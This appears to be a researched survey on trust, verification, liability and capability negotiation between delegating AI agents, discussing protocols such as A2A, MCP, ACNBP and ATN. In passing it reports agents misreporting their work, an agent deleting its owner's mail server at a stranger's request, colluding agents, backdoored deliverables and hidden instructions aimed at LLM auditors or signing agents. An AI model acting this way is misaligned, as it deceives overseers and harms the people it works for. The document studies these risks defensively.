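*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes linking each agent to a responsible person, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same one. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counts only evidence connected to parties the buyer already trusts, deriving a provider's rating from chains of past payments that lead back to the buyer's own network. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating these ratings cost 20 percent of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method based on similar customers. The data covered 66 million transactions worth $6.1 million, or about nine cents each, so it isn't clear how well this would protect larger purchases. *AgentValve* instead limits the money at risk. However many identities an attacker creates, together they can't receive more credit than honest agents have extended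 to the group.

Neither approach stops an agent that earns its reputation honestly and then betrays a customer. Suppose R's owner makes €50 a month from F's company and values each month's income at 0.9 times the previous month's. The future business is then worth 50 × 0.9 / 0.1 = €450. Stealing €300 wouldn't pay, but stealing €10,000 would, and graduated authority makes the larger theft possible when R's score is highest. The method from Nipu and colleagues would detect a decline that shows up in its checks, but not an agent that passes every check until the day it steals.

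The company can keep the amount at stake below what the owner would lose, or require a deposit that the owner forfeits for misconduct, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest. A deposit is especially useful when an operator can cheaply replace an agent after misconduct, a risk that *Tempting the Agent* (2026) warns about. Confidential information is harder to protect this way because it may be worth far more to a competitor than any deposit R's owner would accept.

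Rivals can also manipulate an agent's score by hiring it and falsely reporting that it failed. A harsher penalty for failure lets them do the same damage with fewer false reports. With ω = 3 and trust at 0.75, R would need nine successes to make up for one false report.

All these defences disadvantage honest new agents, which look much like newly created false ones. In Microsoft's draft, a new agent starts at 500 and the default threshold is 700. In the draft's worked example, an agent with a score of 500 is refused even though its identity is valid. If every company used the default, a new agent could never get the work it needs to raise its score. The draft lets a company set a lower threshold for a particular request, which seems the right solution for harmless work. F could ask a new agent for public exchange rates, which are easy to check and require no access to company systems. Tests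 and attestations of skill can also supply some early evidence.

### One level for each skill

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, attach trust to each skill instead of to the agent as a whole. Each skill has one of four levels:

- At "shadow", the agent drafts an action but never carries it out.
- At "assist", a person approves each draft before the agent acts.
- At "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts and a person checks a sample.
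- At "full", the agent acts freely and people review its work afterwards.

F could summarize public research at the "full" level, write to suppliers at "assist", and propose changes to suppliers' bank details only at "shadow". A long record of good summaries would give it no extra authority over bank details. Some actions, such as legal commitments and large refunds, stay restricted regardless of the agent's record.

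Only a person can raise a level, but an ordinary program can lower one after a serious failure. This weakens several of the attacks above, because a manipulated score can't raise an agent's authority without someone's approval. Approving increases takes people's time, however. Larsen and Moghaddam leave open how results should otherwise change a level, and their paper argues for the design without testing it. The level also controls only whether F may use a skill. If F may send internal mail freely, the level alone won't prevent it from putting the wrong information in a message.

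Keeping a separate level for each skill brings back the problem of limited evidence that Miehling and colleagues raised. If R has succeeded in 90 of 100 jobs, the standard error of its success rate is 3 percentage points. If those jobs are divided equally among five skills, the standard error for each skill is nearly 7 points.

An agent's competence varies between skills, so it makes sense to judge it separately for each one. Whether the agent stays within limits should be judged for the agent as a whole, because that depends much more on its owner and on whether someone has hijacked it, which affect all its work at once. If R leaks a question during a currency lookup, F's company should stop sending it confidential market questions too, even if its briefings are as good as ever.

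## Checking delegated work and assigning responsibility

F's company needs to trust R less if it can easily check what R returns. Suppose a delegatee does a job correctly with probability r, and a check catches a share c of its errors before they do harm. The chance that an error slips through is (1 − r)(1 − c). If the company tolerates a chance of at most ε, it needs

r ≥ 1 − ε / (1 − c)

Here are some invented figures for different kinds of work:

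| Work | Errors caught in time | Uncaught errors tolerated | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with good tests | 95% | 1 in 100 | 80% |
| Market briefing | 50% | 1 in 100 | 98% |
| Payment, checked before it goes out | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Payment, checked only afterwards | 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% |

A fairly unreliable programming agent is acceptable if the tests of its code are good, but an agent preparing a briefing must be much more reliable. The two payment rows differ because a bank may not be able to recover the money, so only checks made before the payment help. With code, a programmer can still fix a bug that is found later.

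The formula assumes that errors are accidental, but a hostile delegatee would choose errors that the tests miss. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a delegatee that delivers working software with a hidden backdoor. Good tests therefore reduce the need to trust an agent's competence much more than the need to trust that it will stay within its limits.

### Contract-first decomposition

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a rule called contract-first decomposition, under which F may delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, F splits the task and applies the same rule to each part. F stops splitting when every part matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

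F could split a briefing on copper into four parts:

- this month's prices, which F can compare with the exchange's own figures
- a list of mine closures, each with a link to the owner's announcement
- a price forecast, which the company can score next quarter
- an explanation of why the price fell

The explanation is hard to verify. F could check every claim in it, but an explanation can be wrong even if each claim is true, and checking the listed closures won't reveal one that R left out. Read literally, the rule would forbid F to delegate this part. Elsewhere in the same paper, Tomašev and colleagues allow hard-to-verify work to go to a highly trusted delegatee or to proceed under expensive oversight, which seems more realistic. The treasurer could also write the explanation from the verified parts.

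Negotiating and verifying also cost money. For short, routine tasks with little at stake, the cost could exceed the value of the work, so Tomašev and colleagues would let agents skip the procedure.

The paper that proposes the framework reports no experiments. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends contract-first decomposition to platforms where people offer their own agents' services to clients, but its dataset has yet to be built and no tests have been run. Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments that other researchers designed for other purposes.

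### What each kind of check misses

Tomašev and colleagues list four ways to verify a result: the delegator inspects it, a trusted third party audits it, the delegatee supplies a cryptographic proof, or several agents agree on it.

F can best check a program by running the tests itself, because an agent's statement that they passed is much weaker evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. Of 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them, 69 percent overstated the agent's success. In one case, an agent changed a program to create some missing database tables and reported that this ensured the tables would exist. The agent had made the change, but the program discarded every command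 that was supposed to create a table.

Software can catch many such claims by comparing a report with the log of the work. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that scored 93 percent on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Both methods need the log, which R's owner may not want to share.

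Documents are harder to inspect because a few bad errors can be easy to miss among many correct details. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long workflows in 52 professional fields. By the end, even the frontier models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content. Spot checks only partly solve this. If 5 of the 200 figures in a briefing are wrong and F checks 20 at random, it will miss all five about 59 percent of the time.

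A third-party auditor can help when F lacks the expertise or access to judge the work. But R's owner might pay the auditor for a good result, as can happen with attestations of skill, and if the auditor is a language model, R can hide instructions to it in the work. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) similarly argues that evidence in trust networks is only as trustworthy as whoever does the measuring.

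R can use a cryptographic proof to show that it ran an agreed program on certain data and got a certain result, without revealing the data. For example, R could prove that it correctly calculated an average from its private price records. But the proof doesn't show that the records are accurate or that an average answers the treasurer's question.

Formal proofs can also protect payments. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the parties write a contract that states precisely what must hold, and an agent can act only after a program has checked its proof that the action respects the contract. The contract could limit F to paying approved suppliers the amount on an invoice, but unless it also covered delivery, F could still pay for goods that never arrived.

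In verification by agreement, several agents judge the result and those in the majority share a reward. The method relies on each agent expecting the others to give the true answer. It fails when the agents share a mistake, as the three stock-picking models did, and it can also reward an agent for guessing what the others will say.

Agents may also give a majority too much weight. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, had eight models decide whether a conference should accept 118 research papers. Each paper came with three vague reviews that contradicted the conference's actual decision and one detailed review that supported it. The models sided with the vague majority 48 percent of the time. When they saw only the paper, they reached that same decision 31 percent of the time. (The conference's decision wasn't necessarily right, so the difference is more informative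 than either figure.)

Discussion between agents may not make their answers more accurate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites research in which debating agents switched from correct to incorrect answers under peer pressure, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. F should therefore collect each agent's answer before the agents see one another's.

Because any of these checks can fail, Tomašev and colleagues add a dispute period. F's payment and a deposit from R go into escrow, and R receives both unless F objects in time and posts a matching deposit. A panel of people or agents decides any dispute that software can't settle. If F discovers an error after the period ends, R loses only some of its reputation, which is a weak remedy for a forecast whose errors take a year to appear.

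### R's signed report about S

F can't check S directly, because it has no contract with S and R may want to keep its supplier secret. Tomašev and colleagues propose the following arrangement:

1. S returns the page text to R with a signed statement about the work.
2. R checks the work and writes a short report, for example that S completed its sub-task with a quality score of 0.87.
3. R signs this report and sends it to F with the briefing and S's statement.
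4. F checks the briefing and the signatures. It then has to decide how good R is at judging S, perhaps with the help of a third party that has certified R's checking process.

A valid signature shows that R made the statement and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the statement is true.

Suppose R is honest but careless. S finds a provisional survey of 40 Polish manufacturers, and R's briefing states flatly that Polish manufacturing is shrinking. Every signature is valid, but the treasurer gets a much more confident claim than the survey supports.

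Xie and colleagues found that this kind of mistake is common. They took evidence given to UK parliamentary inquiries, attached two limitations, such as a small sample, to each of two witnesses' claims, and had the same eight models write reports from it. When the models cited one of these claims, they left out both limitations 47 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 20 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 65 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash. Reminding the models of their duties reduced the average to 33 percent. Human annotators disagreed widely about when a report had dropped the limitations, so these figures are better for comparing models than as absolute rates.

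The models handled plain factual errors much better. In a test with US Supreme Court cases, Xie and colleagues planted a false fact in one side's argument, and only 2.9 percent of the models' rulings repeated it, though some models may have remembered the cases. Without a reminder of their duties, the models pointed out the error in only 9 percent of rulings. If R behaved like this, F would usually get the right fact without learning that S had made a mistake.

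R can also leave out a warning because its model is weak. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), a strong orchestrator that opened a forged file noticed that the file had no stated source and almost never believed it. When a weaker sub-agent read the file and reported back, its report usually didn't mention the missing source. The problem didn't occur when the sub-agent used the same strong model as the orchestrator.

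Keeping outside text away from F protects it from injection but has this drawback. F's company could partly compensate by requiring R to state each source's publisher, date and limitations in separate fields. The company could also fetch a few of S's pages itself and compare them with R's report, which over time would show how well R checks. R's own description of its checking is less useful. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes models that promise to read every file individually but then run a batch check.

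Suppose R and S collude because the same dishonest owner runs both. S invents the page text, R gives it a high score, and both sign. Every signature check passes, and certifying R's checking process doesn't help if R skips it.

A more complete record would help only somewhat. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026), each agent signs every message it passes on and includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous message. An auditor can then detect whether anyone has altered, reordered or removed a step, and can use a language model to look for agents that followed the protocol but behaved maliciously.

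In tests with teams of four agents, one of them malicious, the system named the culprit 98 percent of the time, although it sometimes named two agents. The rate was 83 percent when an agent passed on a false intermediate result, as S would here. Laws and colleagues told the model to assume an attack had taken place, so the tests don't measure how often it would accuse an honest agent. Laws and colleagues also assume an honest auditor and no collusion, so their guarantees don't cover this version of R and S.

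To detect collusion, F's company needs evidence from outside the chain. The news archive's log would show whether S opened the reports that R cites. For public web pages, the company could fetch a sample or ask a research agent with a different owner. The signed record would still be useful afterwards, because R's owner couldn't deny what R had signed. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that such a record has to include each agent's permissions and the conditions on them, as well as the fact that delegation took place.

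### Who pays for a mistake

Tomašev and colleagues would have liability follow the contracts. If S's error costs F's company money, the company claims it from R's owner. R's owner can't refuse by blaming S, and has to recover the money from S's owner under their own agreement. (The agents themselves don't pay. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places ultimate responsibility on an agent's owner.) This arrangement gives R's owner a good reason to check S, and the company doesn't have to track S down.

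The company can recover only what its contract with R's owner allows. If a bad briefing costs the company €200,000 and the contract caps liability at €5,000, the company bears the other €195,000, no matter how careless S was.

It's also unclear whose reputation should suffer. *RAILS* (2026), a proposed system for settling transactions between agents, gives an example in which a broker agent hires a carrier agent for an orchestrator, and the carrier exceeds a price limit. There is no standard answer today about which of the three should bear the consequences. *RAILS* would count an agent's choice of delegatee towards its record, so R's record would suffer if it hired S carelessly.

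A contract can settle disputes only between its own parties. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's mail server because someone else asked it to. One could blame the person who asked, the agent, or the owner, who hadn't configured access controls.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that responsibility should fall on whoever was best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. An agent's provider would be responsible for actions beyond the agent's scope, and a customer for knowingly overriding a warning. This seems fairer to outsiders, but the parties will often disagree about who was best placed. F's company would do better to agree on as much of this as possible with R's owner in advance.

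### Liability firebreaks

The treasurer can't audit every agent in a long chain, so Tomašev and colleagues propose liability firebreaks. These are points, agreed in advance, at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens below it in the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for fresh authority. Before hiring S, for example, R would have to guarantee S's work or get the treasurer's approval.

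A guarantee is worth no more than R's owner can pay, so the company should also ask for insurance or a deposit.

The treasurer's approval may not be much of a safeguard either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for agents, concedes that its design can record who approved an action but can't stop people from approving actions without evaluating them. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", where a person has no meaningful control and is included only to absorb liability. A treasurer who saw only S's name and an "approve" button would be in that position.

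To avoid asking so often, a company can approve rules in advance. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a "delegation envelope", inside which an agent acts alone. At the boundary it must ask, and outside it must escalate or do nothing. When it is uncertain whether an action a meets the rules, the agent may go ahead only if

P(a meets the rules) ≥ α(severity of a)

The threshold α, the confidence an agent needs to act without asking, never falls as severity rises. If α is 0.8 for collecting text from a new website and 0.999 for a payment, an agent that is 90 percent sure could collect the text but would have to ask before paying. Agents are often overconfident, so for payments the company should use rules that ordinary software can check.

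### Agents that never object

R will stop at a firebreak only if software forces it to or R recognizes that something needs a decision. In a cockpit with a steep authority gradient, a senior pilot may give a junior one too little information, and the junior may be reluctant to question a bad order. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar problems between agents. F might overestimate R and give it an unsuitable task, and R might accept because models tend to follow instructions and agree with whoever gives the instructions.

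They also borrow a term from management theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that a subordinate follows without thinking critically about them. In a language model, safety training and system instructions determine this range. Suppose the treasurer asks about the outlook for Georgia, meaning the country. F passes the request on, R takes it to mean the US state, and S collects pages about Atlanta. S's pages are accurate and R's summary is faithful, so both can pass their checks even though the briefing is useless.

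Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested deference in a chain of five agents that planned a medical treatment. One agent recommended the correct plan, then another, playing a biased senior clinician, recommended a wrong one. An auditor and a summarizer came last. When their instructions emphasized the clinician's experience, the final plan was wrong in all ten runs, although the instructions also mentioned that authorities can be wrong. Without this emphasis, the plan was right in all ten. The auditor was supposed to check only things like allergies and doses, so it had little scope to object. A few words in the instructions can therefore disable a safeguard, but the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

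Later agents in a chain may not correct earlier agents' errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Newer models may be more willing to disagree. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) notes that the newest models were less sycophantic on recent benchmarks. But it also mentions a study in which an agent assessing sales leads nearly always believed a sales representative with a stake in the outcome when the company's own records contradicted the representative's claim.

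Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question requests that are technically safe but ambiguous. To avoid confirmation fatigue, agents should ask mostly when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. They also call for steeper authority gradients for irreversible tasks. This is hard to reconcile with their warning about such gradients, since an objection is most useful just before an irreversible mistake. Perhaps they mean only tighter control from above. F's company could tightly control what R may do and still require R to state how it understands each request before it starts. If R had replied "Georgia, USA", F could have corrected it before S fetched a single page.

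## How agents can state and agree on capabilities

Asking which Georgia the treasurer means takes one message each way. F and R may have more to settle before R starts, such as which services R may use, how long it has, how much it may spend and whether it may bring in S. Capability negotiation is an exchange of messages in which two agents settle what one will do for the other, with which permissions and on what terms. It is easy to confuse with its neighbours:

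| Step | Question for F | What usually answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Who offers market briefings, and at what address? | A registry or an agent card |
| Authentication | Is this really R? | A signature or certificate |
| Authorization | May R read the news archive for F? | A token and a policy enforcement point that checks it |
| Capability negotiation | Will R cover six markets in half an hour without hiring anyone? | An agreement between F and R |
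| Bargaining over price | Will R do it for $3 or for $5? | Offers and counter-offers |

Agreeing to read only the news archive doesn't give R access to it. R still needs a token that the archive accepts, and holding one doesn't oblige R to write anything.

Software can usually combine two sets of limits on R's permissions by keeping only what both sides allow. It can't settle a price that way, because a lower price helps F and hurts R's owner by the same amount.

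### Contract Net and the FIPA languages

Reid Smith published the Contract Net Protocol in 1980 for networks of computers that divide a problem among themselves. The computer with a task to hand out is the manager, and the others are potential contractors.

1. The manager announces the task. The announcement briefly describes the work and states who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes.
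2. Each contractor compares the announcements it has received and bids on the tasks that suit it.
3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task to the best bidder.
4. The contractor does the work and reports the result. It can also announce parts of the task itself, and so become a manager in turn.

An overloaded contractor can choose not to bid. Smith's machines were cooperating parts of one system, so the manager could trust their bids. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (Huang, Sheriff and colleagues, 2025) lists what is missing for agents that don't know each other, including checks on a bidder's skill, protection against altered messages and bargaining beyond a simple bid.

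The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) later standardized the messages agents send each other. In its agent communication language, each message has a label for what the sender is doing, such as proposing or refusing, and can name an ontology, a shared vocabulary that defines the terms in the message. In FIPA's version of Contract Net, one agent sends a call for proposals. Other agents propose or refuse before a deadline, the first agent accepts or rejects each proposal, and the winner reports a result or a failure. In an iterated version, the first agent can revise its call and ask for new proposals, which comes close to a counter-offer.

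FIPA defined the labels by the sender's beliefs and intentions. For example, an agent that sends an "inform" message is supposed to believe its content. F can't inspect R's beliefs, so the standard can't help F decide whether to rely on R's proposal. Huang and colleagues similarly note that FIPA's protocol relies on agents to report their own skills.

### Automated trust negotiation

In 2000, William Winsborough, Kent Seamons and Vicki Jones worked on a different problem, in which two strangers hold credentials that they won't show to just anyone. In automated trust negotiation, each credential has its own rule for what the other side must show first. Suppose F's company sends confidential questions only to licensed research firms, and R shows its licence only to registered companies:

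1. F asks to see R's licence.
2. R replies that it first needs proof that F's company is registered.
3. F sends the company's registration certificate, which it may show to anyone.
4. R checks the certificate and sends its licence.
5. F checks the licence and sends its question.

If F could show the certificate only to licensed firms, neither side could go first, and the negotiation would fail even though each has what the other wants.

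Winsborough, Seamons and Jones described two strategies for exchanging credentials. An eager agent sends every credential as soon as the rules allow, which is quick but reveals more than necessary. A parsimonious agent exchanges requests until both sides know which credentials they need, and then sends only those. In *Towards Automated Trust Negotiation in MAS*, Bergenti, Rossi and Tomaiuolo proposed a protocol for exchanging credentials in multi-agent systems.

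Agents that don't know each other can use this method to decide whether to deal with each other. F and R would still have to agree on what R will deliver and when.

### What A2A and MCP settle

In A2A version 1.0, F starts from R's agent card, which lists R's skills, the addresses where F can reach R, the protocol version at each address, and the formats R accepts and returns. For example, the agent in the Agentic AI Foundation's sample card accepts text and returns text or the status of a task. F chooses an address and puts the protocol version in each request's header.

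Any other terms usually go into the request as ordinary language. In a sample request from Ghumare, the client asks for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco's airport and adds "avoid tolls". The remote model will probably interpret this correctly, but the request has no separate field for tolls that ordinary software could check.

R can respond with a question, a request for credentials or a rejection of the task. Google Cloud lists rejection as a final state, along with completion, failure and cancellation, so F would have to submit a new task to try different terms.

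Core A2A has no standard way for agents to agree on the price, the deadline, R's permissions, whether R may hire other agents or what R may keep afterwards. Developers can add some of these through extensions. A2A Project's *Extensions* explains that an agent declares the extensions it supports on its card, and a client opts in when it makes a request. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes one from Twilio for stating how quickly an agent responds, which the core card doesn't cover, and another that adds a trust handshake. Payments have a separate extension, AP2, whose first version is an early alpha.

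F and R could also negotiate in plain messages, since A2A doesn't limit how long they can talk. But their agreement would exist only as text that two models have read, which a policy enforcement point can't reliably enforce.

Through the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the client and server began with an "initialize" exchange in which they agreed on a protocol version and told each other which optional features they supported. The July 2026 revision removed this exchange. MCP's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) states, "There is no negotiation handshake."

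What remains works request by request:

- Each request carries the protocol version, and the client also sends its identity and the features it supports.
- If the server doesn't support that version, it returns an error with a list of those it does. The client picks one and tries again, or tells the user that none will work.
- A client that wants to know the server's features in advance can ask for them. Every server must be able to answer, but no client has to ask.
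- Either side can announce optional extensions. If only one side supports an extension, that side must fall back to the core protocol or refuse the request.

The two programs thus agree on how to communicate, but not on what one will do for the other. The July revision also removed the session in which they might have stored such an agreement. According to Model Context Protocol, a server that needs to remember something between calls should give the client an explicit handle to send back each time. The programs would have to pass a negotiated limit in the same way, or in a token.

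MCP lets a tool pause for an answer. The server replies that it needs more input, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. In the announcement, Supabase's head of product gives the example of confirming a new project's cost before creating it. The user can accept or decline the price, but the protocol has no message for suggesting a lower one.

### The Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol

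ACNBP, which Huang and colleagues proposed in June 2025, is in effect a Contract Net for strangers. It relies on an Agent Name Service, a directory modelled on the system that translates internet names into addresses. If F used it to hire a research agent, the ten steps would be:

1. F sends the directory the service it needs, its constraints and its security requirements, and gets back a list of candidates.
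2. F ranks the candidates by fit, credentials, reputation, cost and risk.
3. F sends each agent on its shortlist a signed session request with its identity, protocol version and security settings.
4. Each candidate replies with a signed session offer that contains its credentials and a detailed description of what it can do.
5. F sets up an encrypted channel with each of them.
6. F chooses R and sends it an acceptance that specifies the work and the level of service. It sends the others rejections.
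7. R signs a binding commitment to the work, the terms and the quality guarantees.
8. R does the work while F monitors it.
9. F either accepts the result or aborts, which can trigger clean-up and compensation.
10. The agents and the directory record the outcome, including any change in R's reputation.

Huang and colleagues define a capability in this protocol as a service that an agent can provide, specified by its description, input, output, constraints and security requirements. This makes it closer to a skill than to a permission. Both agents sign the result of their negotiation, called the binding, which lists the two agents, the services and the terms.

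Before binding, F is supposed to check that R's offer is consistent with what F requested. The formats must match, both sides must mean the same thing by the words, and R must have enough capacity, authority and security and be able to meet the deadline. Software can easily compare formats and deadlines. Checking that both sides mean the same thing is much harder, and it is the check that would have caught the mistake about Georgia.

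Huang and colleagues give an invented example in which a legal agent needs a confidential contract translated into French within 24 hours. It finds four translation agents, ranks them and rejects the cheapest because its security is too weak. It then chooses a government-certified agent over a fast one and an expensive corporate one. The chosen agent signs a commitment with penalty clauses, does the job well and gains reputation. The example illustrates the order of the steps, but the paper includes no measurements. There is an open-source reference implementation.

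The paper says that negotiations can take several rounds, but none of the protocol's ten steps is a counter-offer. R makes an offer in step 4, and F accepts or rejects it in step 6. The paper also has no rule for combining F's terms with R's, so two programs that follow it could reach different agreements from the same starting positions. If F doesn't like R's offer, in practice it has to choose another agent, which works only if one is available.

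The encrypted channel could also be set up earlier. Candidates describe their services in detail before it exists, so an eavesdropper could read the offers unless they are encrypted at a lower level. In step 9, F alone judges whether the work was good enough, and R has no chance to object before its reputation suffers.

### The Agent Trust Negotiation draft

Somoza (2026), in *Agent Trust Negotiation*, is much more precise about combining terms. Despite the similar name, this protocol (ATN) has little to do with the credential exchange from 2000. It produces an agreement on what two agents may do together, and it uses four signed documents:

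- A capability manifest states what an agent is willing to do, within which limits, and what it refuses to do. It must have an expiry date.
- A delegation chain shows who authorized the agent, link by link, and where to check for revocation.
- A provenance attestation can include evidence of how someone built the software, fingerprints of the model and its system prompt, and evidence about the machine it runs on. All three parts are optional.
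- A session receipt records what the agents agreed.

F would first fetch R's documents and check their signatures. The handshake then takes four messages:

1. In a "hello", F names the capabilities it wants, the duration and the purpose, and points to its own documents.
2. R checks them, combines F's terms with its own and replies with an "offer".
3. F sends an "accept" that repeats the offered terms.
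4. R sends a signed "receipt", which F countersigns.

F can send a counter-offer instead of accepting the offer, but at most twice. The whole handshake may take at most four round trips and must finish within 30 seconds. The draft shows the format of the four main messages but not of a counter-offer.

R combines the terms one by one, by fixed rules:

- For a list, such as permitted actions, it keeps only the entries on both sides' lists. If nothing is left, the agents drop the capability.
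- For a numerical limit, it takes the lower number.
- For a setting with a fixed order, it takes the stricter value. On hiring other agents, for example, the values from loosest to strictest are "same scope", "fresh handshake required" and "forbidden".
- All preconditions from both sides apply.
- If either side refuses something outright, it is out, whatever the other terms are.

This resembles Muruaga's rule for delegation, in which permissions intersect and prohibitions accumulate. Because the rules are fixed, F's software can repeat R's calculation and reject an offer that doesn't match the result.

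The rules apply only if both agents use the same definition of the capability. Each manifest entry therefore includes the address and cryptographic fingerprint of a document that defines the capability. If F and R both list "data-read" but point to different definitions, the software treats them as two different capabilities and drops both. This prevents a silent misunderstanding, but the match also fails whenever two firms have each written their own definition. Somoza proposes a public registry with seven standard capabilities, but their definitions are still marked "TBD".

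The delegation chain needs work too. Each link's permissions must be a subset of the previous link's. In the draft's sample, an organization gives a department permission to deploy agents and delegate to them, and the department then gives an agent permission to read data and run tasks. Neither of the agent's permissions is in the department's list, so software that applied the rule literally would reject the sample.

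ATN doesn't enforce anything, as Somoza acknowledges. If R signs a refusal to make payments and then makes a payment, F's company can use the receipt as evidence in a dispute. For high-stakes work such as payments, Somoza requires separate enforcement, for example a proxy that checks every outgoing call against the agreed terms. Agents may publish receipts in a public log, which makes later tampering easy to detect. F's company might not want to, because a receipt shows who deals with whom and can reveal why.

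Somoza allows 0.5 to 1.5 seconds for a first handshake and 0.15 to 0.3 seconds for later ones, though the items listed for the first add up to only about 0.3 to 0.7 seconds. Either delay is negligible for a market briefing. These figures are estimates, because the only implementation on record is Somoza's own unaudited prototype. In the prototype's test, two synthetic agents with different limits reached the agreement the rules require.

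The draft also has weak standing because it was an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards. It hadn't become a working group document, let alone a standard. Somoza posted it on 29 May 2026, and it was due to expire on 30 November 2026. No later version seems to have replaced it.

### A trusted intermediary for the handshake

Somoza doesn't specify where an agent keeps its signing key. If F's model can use the key freely, a hidden instruction in a web page could get it to sign terms that the treasurer would never accept. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, avoid this by giving the handshake to a kernel, a security program that stands between an agent and everything outside it. *InterSAGE*, from the same laboratory, describes the handshake in more detail:

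1. F asks its kernel for a session with R. The kernel checks both agents' identity cards against a global registry. Each card states the most that its agent may ever do.
2. F's kernel signs a fresh random number and sends it to R's kernel, which checks the signature and replies with a signed random number of its own.
3. The kernels calculate the permissions for the session.
4. Each kernel issues its agent a token with those permissions and an expiry time.

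The calculation in step 3 is another intersection:

S_session = S_policy ∩ S_F ∩ S_R

S_F and S_R are the two agents' maximum permissions. S_policy is what R's policy grants to an agent like F. For instance, R might deal only with agents from developers it trusts.

F's model never handles the private key, so an attacker who hijacks it can't forge F's identity or expand the token's permissions. The attacker could still get F to request a session that is within F's maximum but that the treasurer doesn't want, so it seems sensible for F's company to also limit the terms of each request in ordinary software.

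The kernel can run in different places. In *AgentKernel*, it runs locally and relies on the remote registry. *InterSAGE* also allows a separate trusted service to relay the messages and issue the tokens, or the two firms' kernels to communicate directly. A shared service saves work because it can keep a record of the cards it has already checked, but F's company and R's owner would have to find one they both trust. Direct contact needs no intermediary but takes longer, since each kernel has to consult the registry itself. All these arrangements depend on the registry, which could issue a false card if an attacker took it over.

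As written, the handshake in *InterSAGE* has two security problems. First, each kernel signs its own random number, but it should sign the other's to prove that it is answering now. An attacker could open a session with R, receive R's signed number and pass it on to F while posing as R. Second, the kernels calculate a shared secret from the two numbers and two signatures they have just exchanged, so the attacker, or a service that relays the messages, could calculate it too. Both problems have standard solutions. *InterSAGE* is a position paper and leaves detailed proofs and performance tests to later work.

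The intersection itself is harder to fix. Suppose F's company doesn't let F browse the open web and hires R partly for that reason. Browsing is in S_R but not in S_F, so the formula, read literally, removes it from the session. Intersection makes sense for R's access to the company's own systems, but not for tools that R brings to the job.

Both designs also let an agent create sub-agents, which receive identity cards with narrower permissions than their parent's. In *InterSAGE*, such a card can't cross from one organization to another. So F could create a helper inside the company, but would have to deal with R through a session.

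Neither design covers much beyond permissions. *InterSAGE* lets agents advertise prices and mentions that they can negotiate payment during the handshake, but it has no step for making an offer or counter-offer. ATN is therefore the best of these protocols for negotiating an exchange with several terms.

### F and R negotiate

Suppose F wants a briefing on six markets. F and R use the same definition of a briefing, which lets each side list the services that R may call. F's manifest has to include briefings as well, with its limits as a customer, because the rules need an entry from each side. The two manifests combine as follows:

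| Term | F's limit | R's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services R may call | News archive, market data, public web pages | The same three and a social media feed | News archive, market data, public web pages |
| Longest time | 1,800 seconds | 3,600 seconds | 1,800 seconds |
| Highest cost | $5 | $8 | $5 |
| Hiring other agents | Forbidden | Same scope | Forbidden |

The conversation might then go like this:

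1. F says hello and asks for all six markets within 900 seconds, because the treasurer has a meeting soon.
2. R applies the rules. It can finish only four markets in 900 seconds, so it offers those four.
3. F makes a counter-offer of 1,800 seconds for all six, which is still within its own limit.
4. R accepts the longer time but offers only five markets. It has left out Poland, because only S can collect the Polish pages and the combined terms forbid R to hire anyone.
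5. F's instructions are to get all six or none, so it uses its second and last counter-offer to ask for Poland again.
6. R rejects the request, and the talks end without a receipt.

Taking the intersection of the two sides' lists settles the services at once. Neither side gives up anything important, since R can easily work without the social media feed. Even if the talks had succeeded, F would still have had to arrange a token for the archive.

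The agents need a counter-offer to settle the time limit because 900 seconds is only F's opening request. F can get more markets by allowing more time, and no fixed rule could make that trade without knowing how much F values time and additional markets.

The talks fail over S, even though the rule produces a clear result, "forbidden". The rule combines what each side permits, but it doesn't account for what R needs to do the work. R has to notice that it can't cover Poland on those terms and leave Poland out. A less careful R might sign for all six markets and then hire S anyway. The receipt would prove that R had broken the agreement, but only if F's company found out about S.

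F doesn't learn why Poland is missing either, because the offer has no field for reasons. The treasurer might have approved S, but 30 seconds is hardly enough time to ask. F could take the job to another agent, as it would under ACNBP, or the treasurer could look into the failure afterwards and change F's limit.

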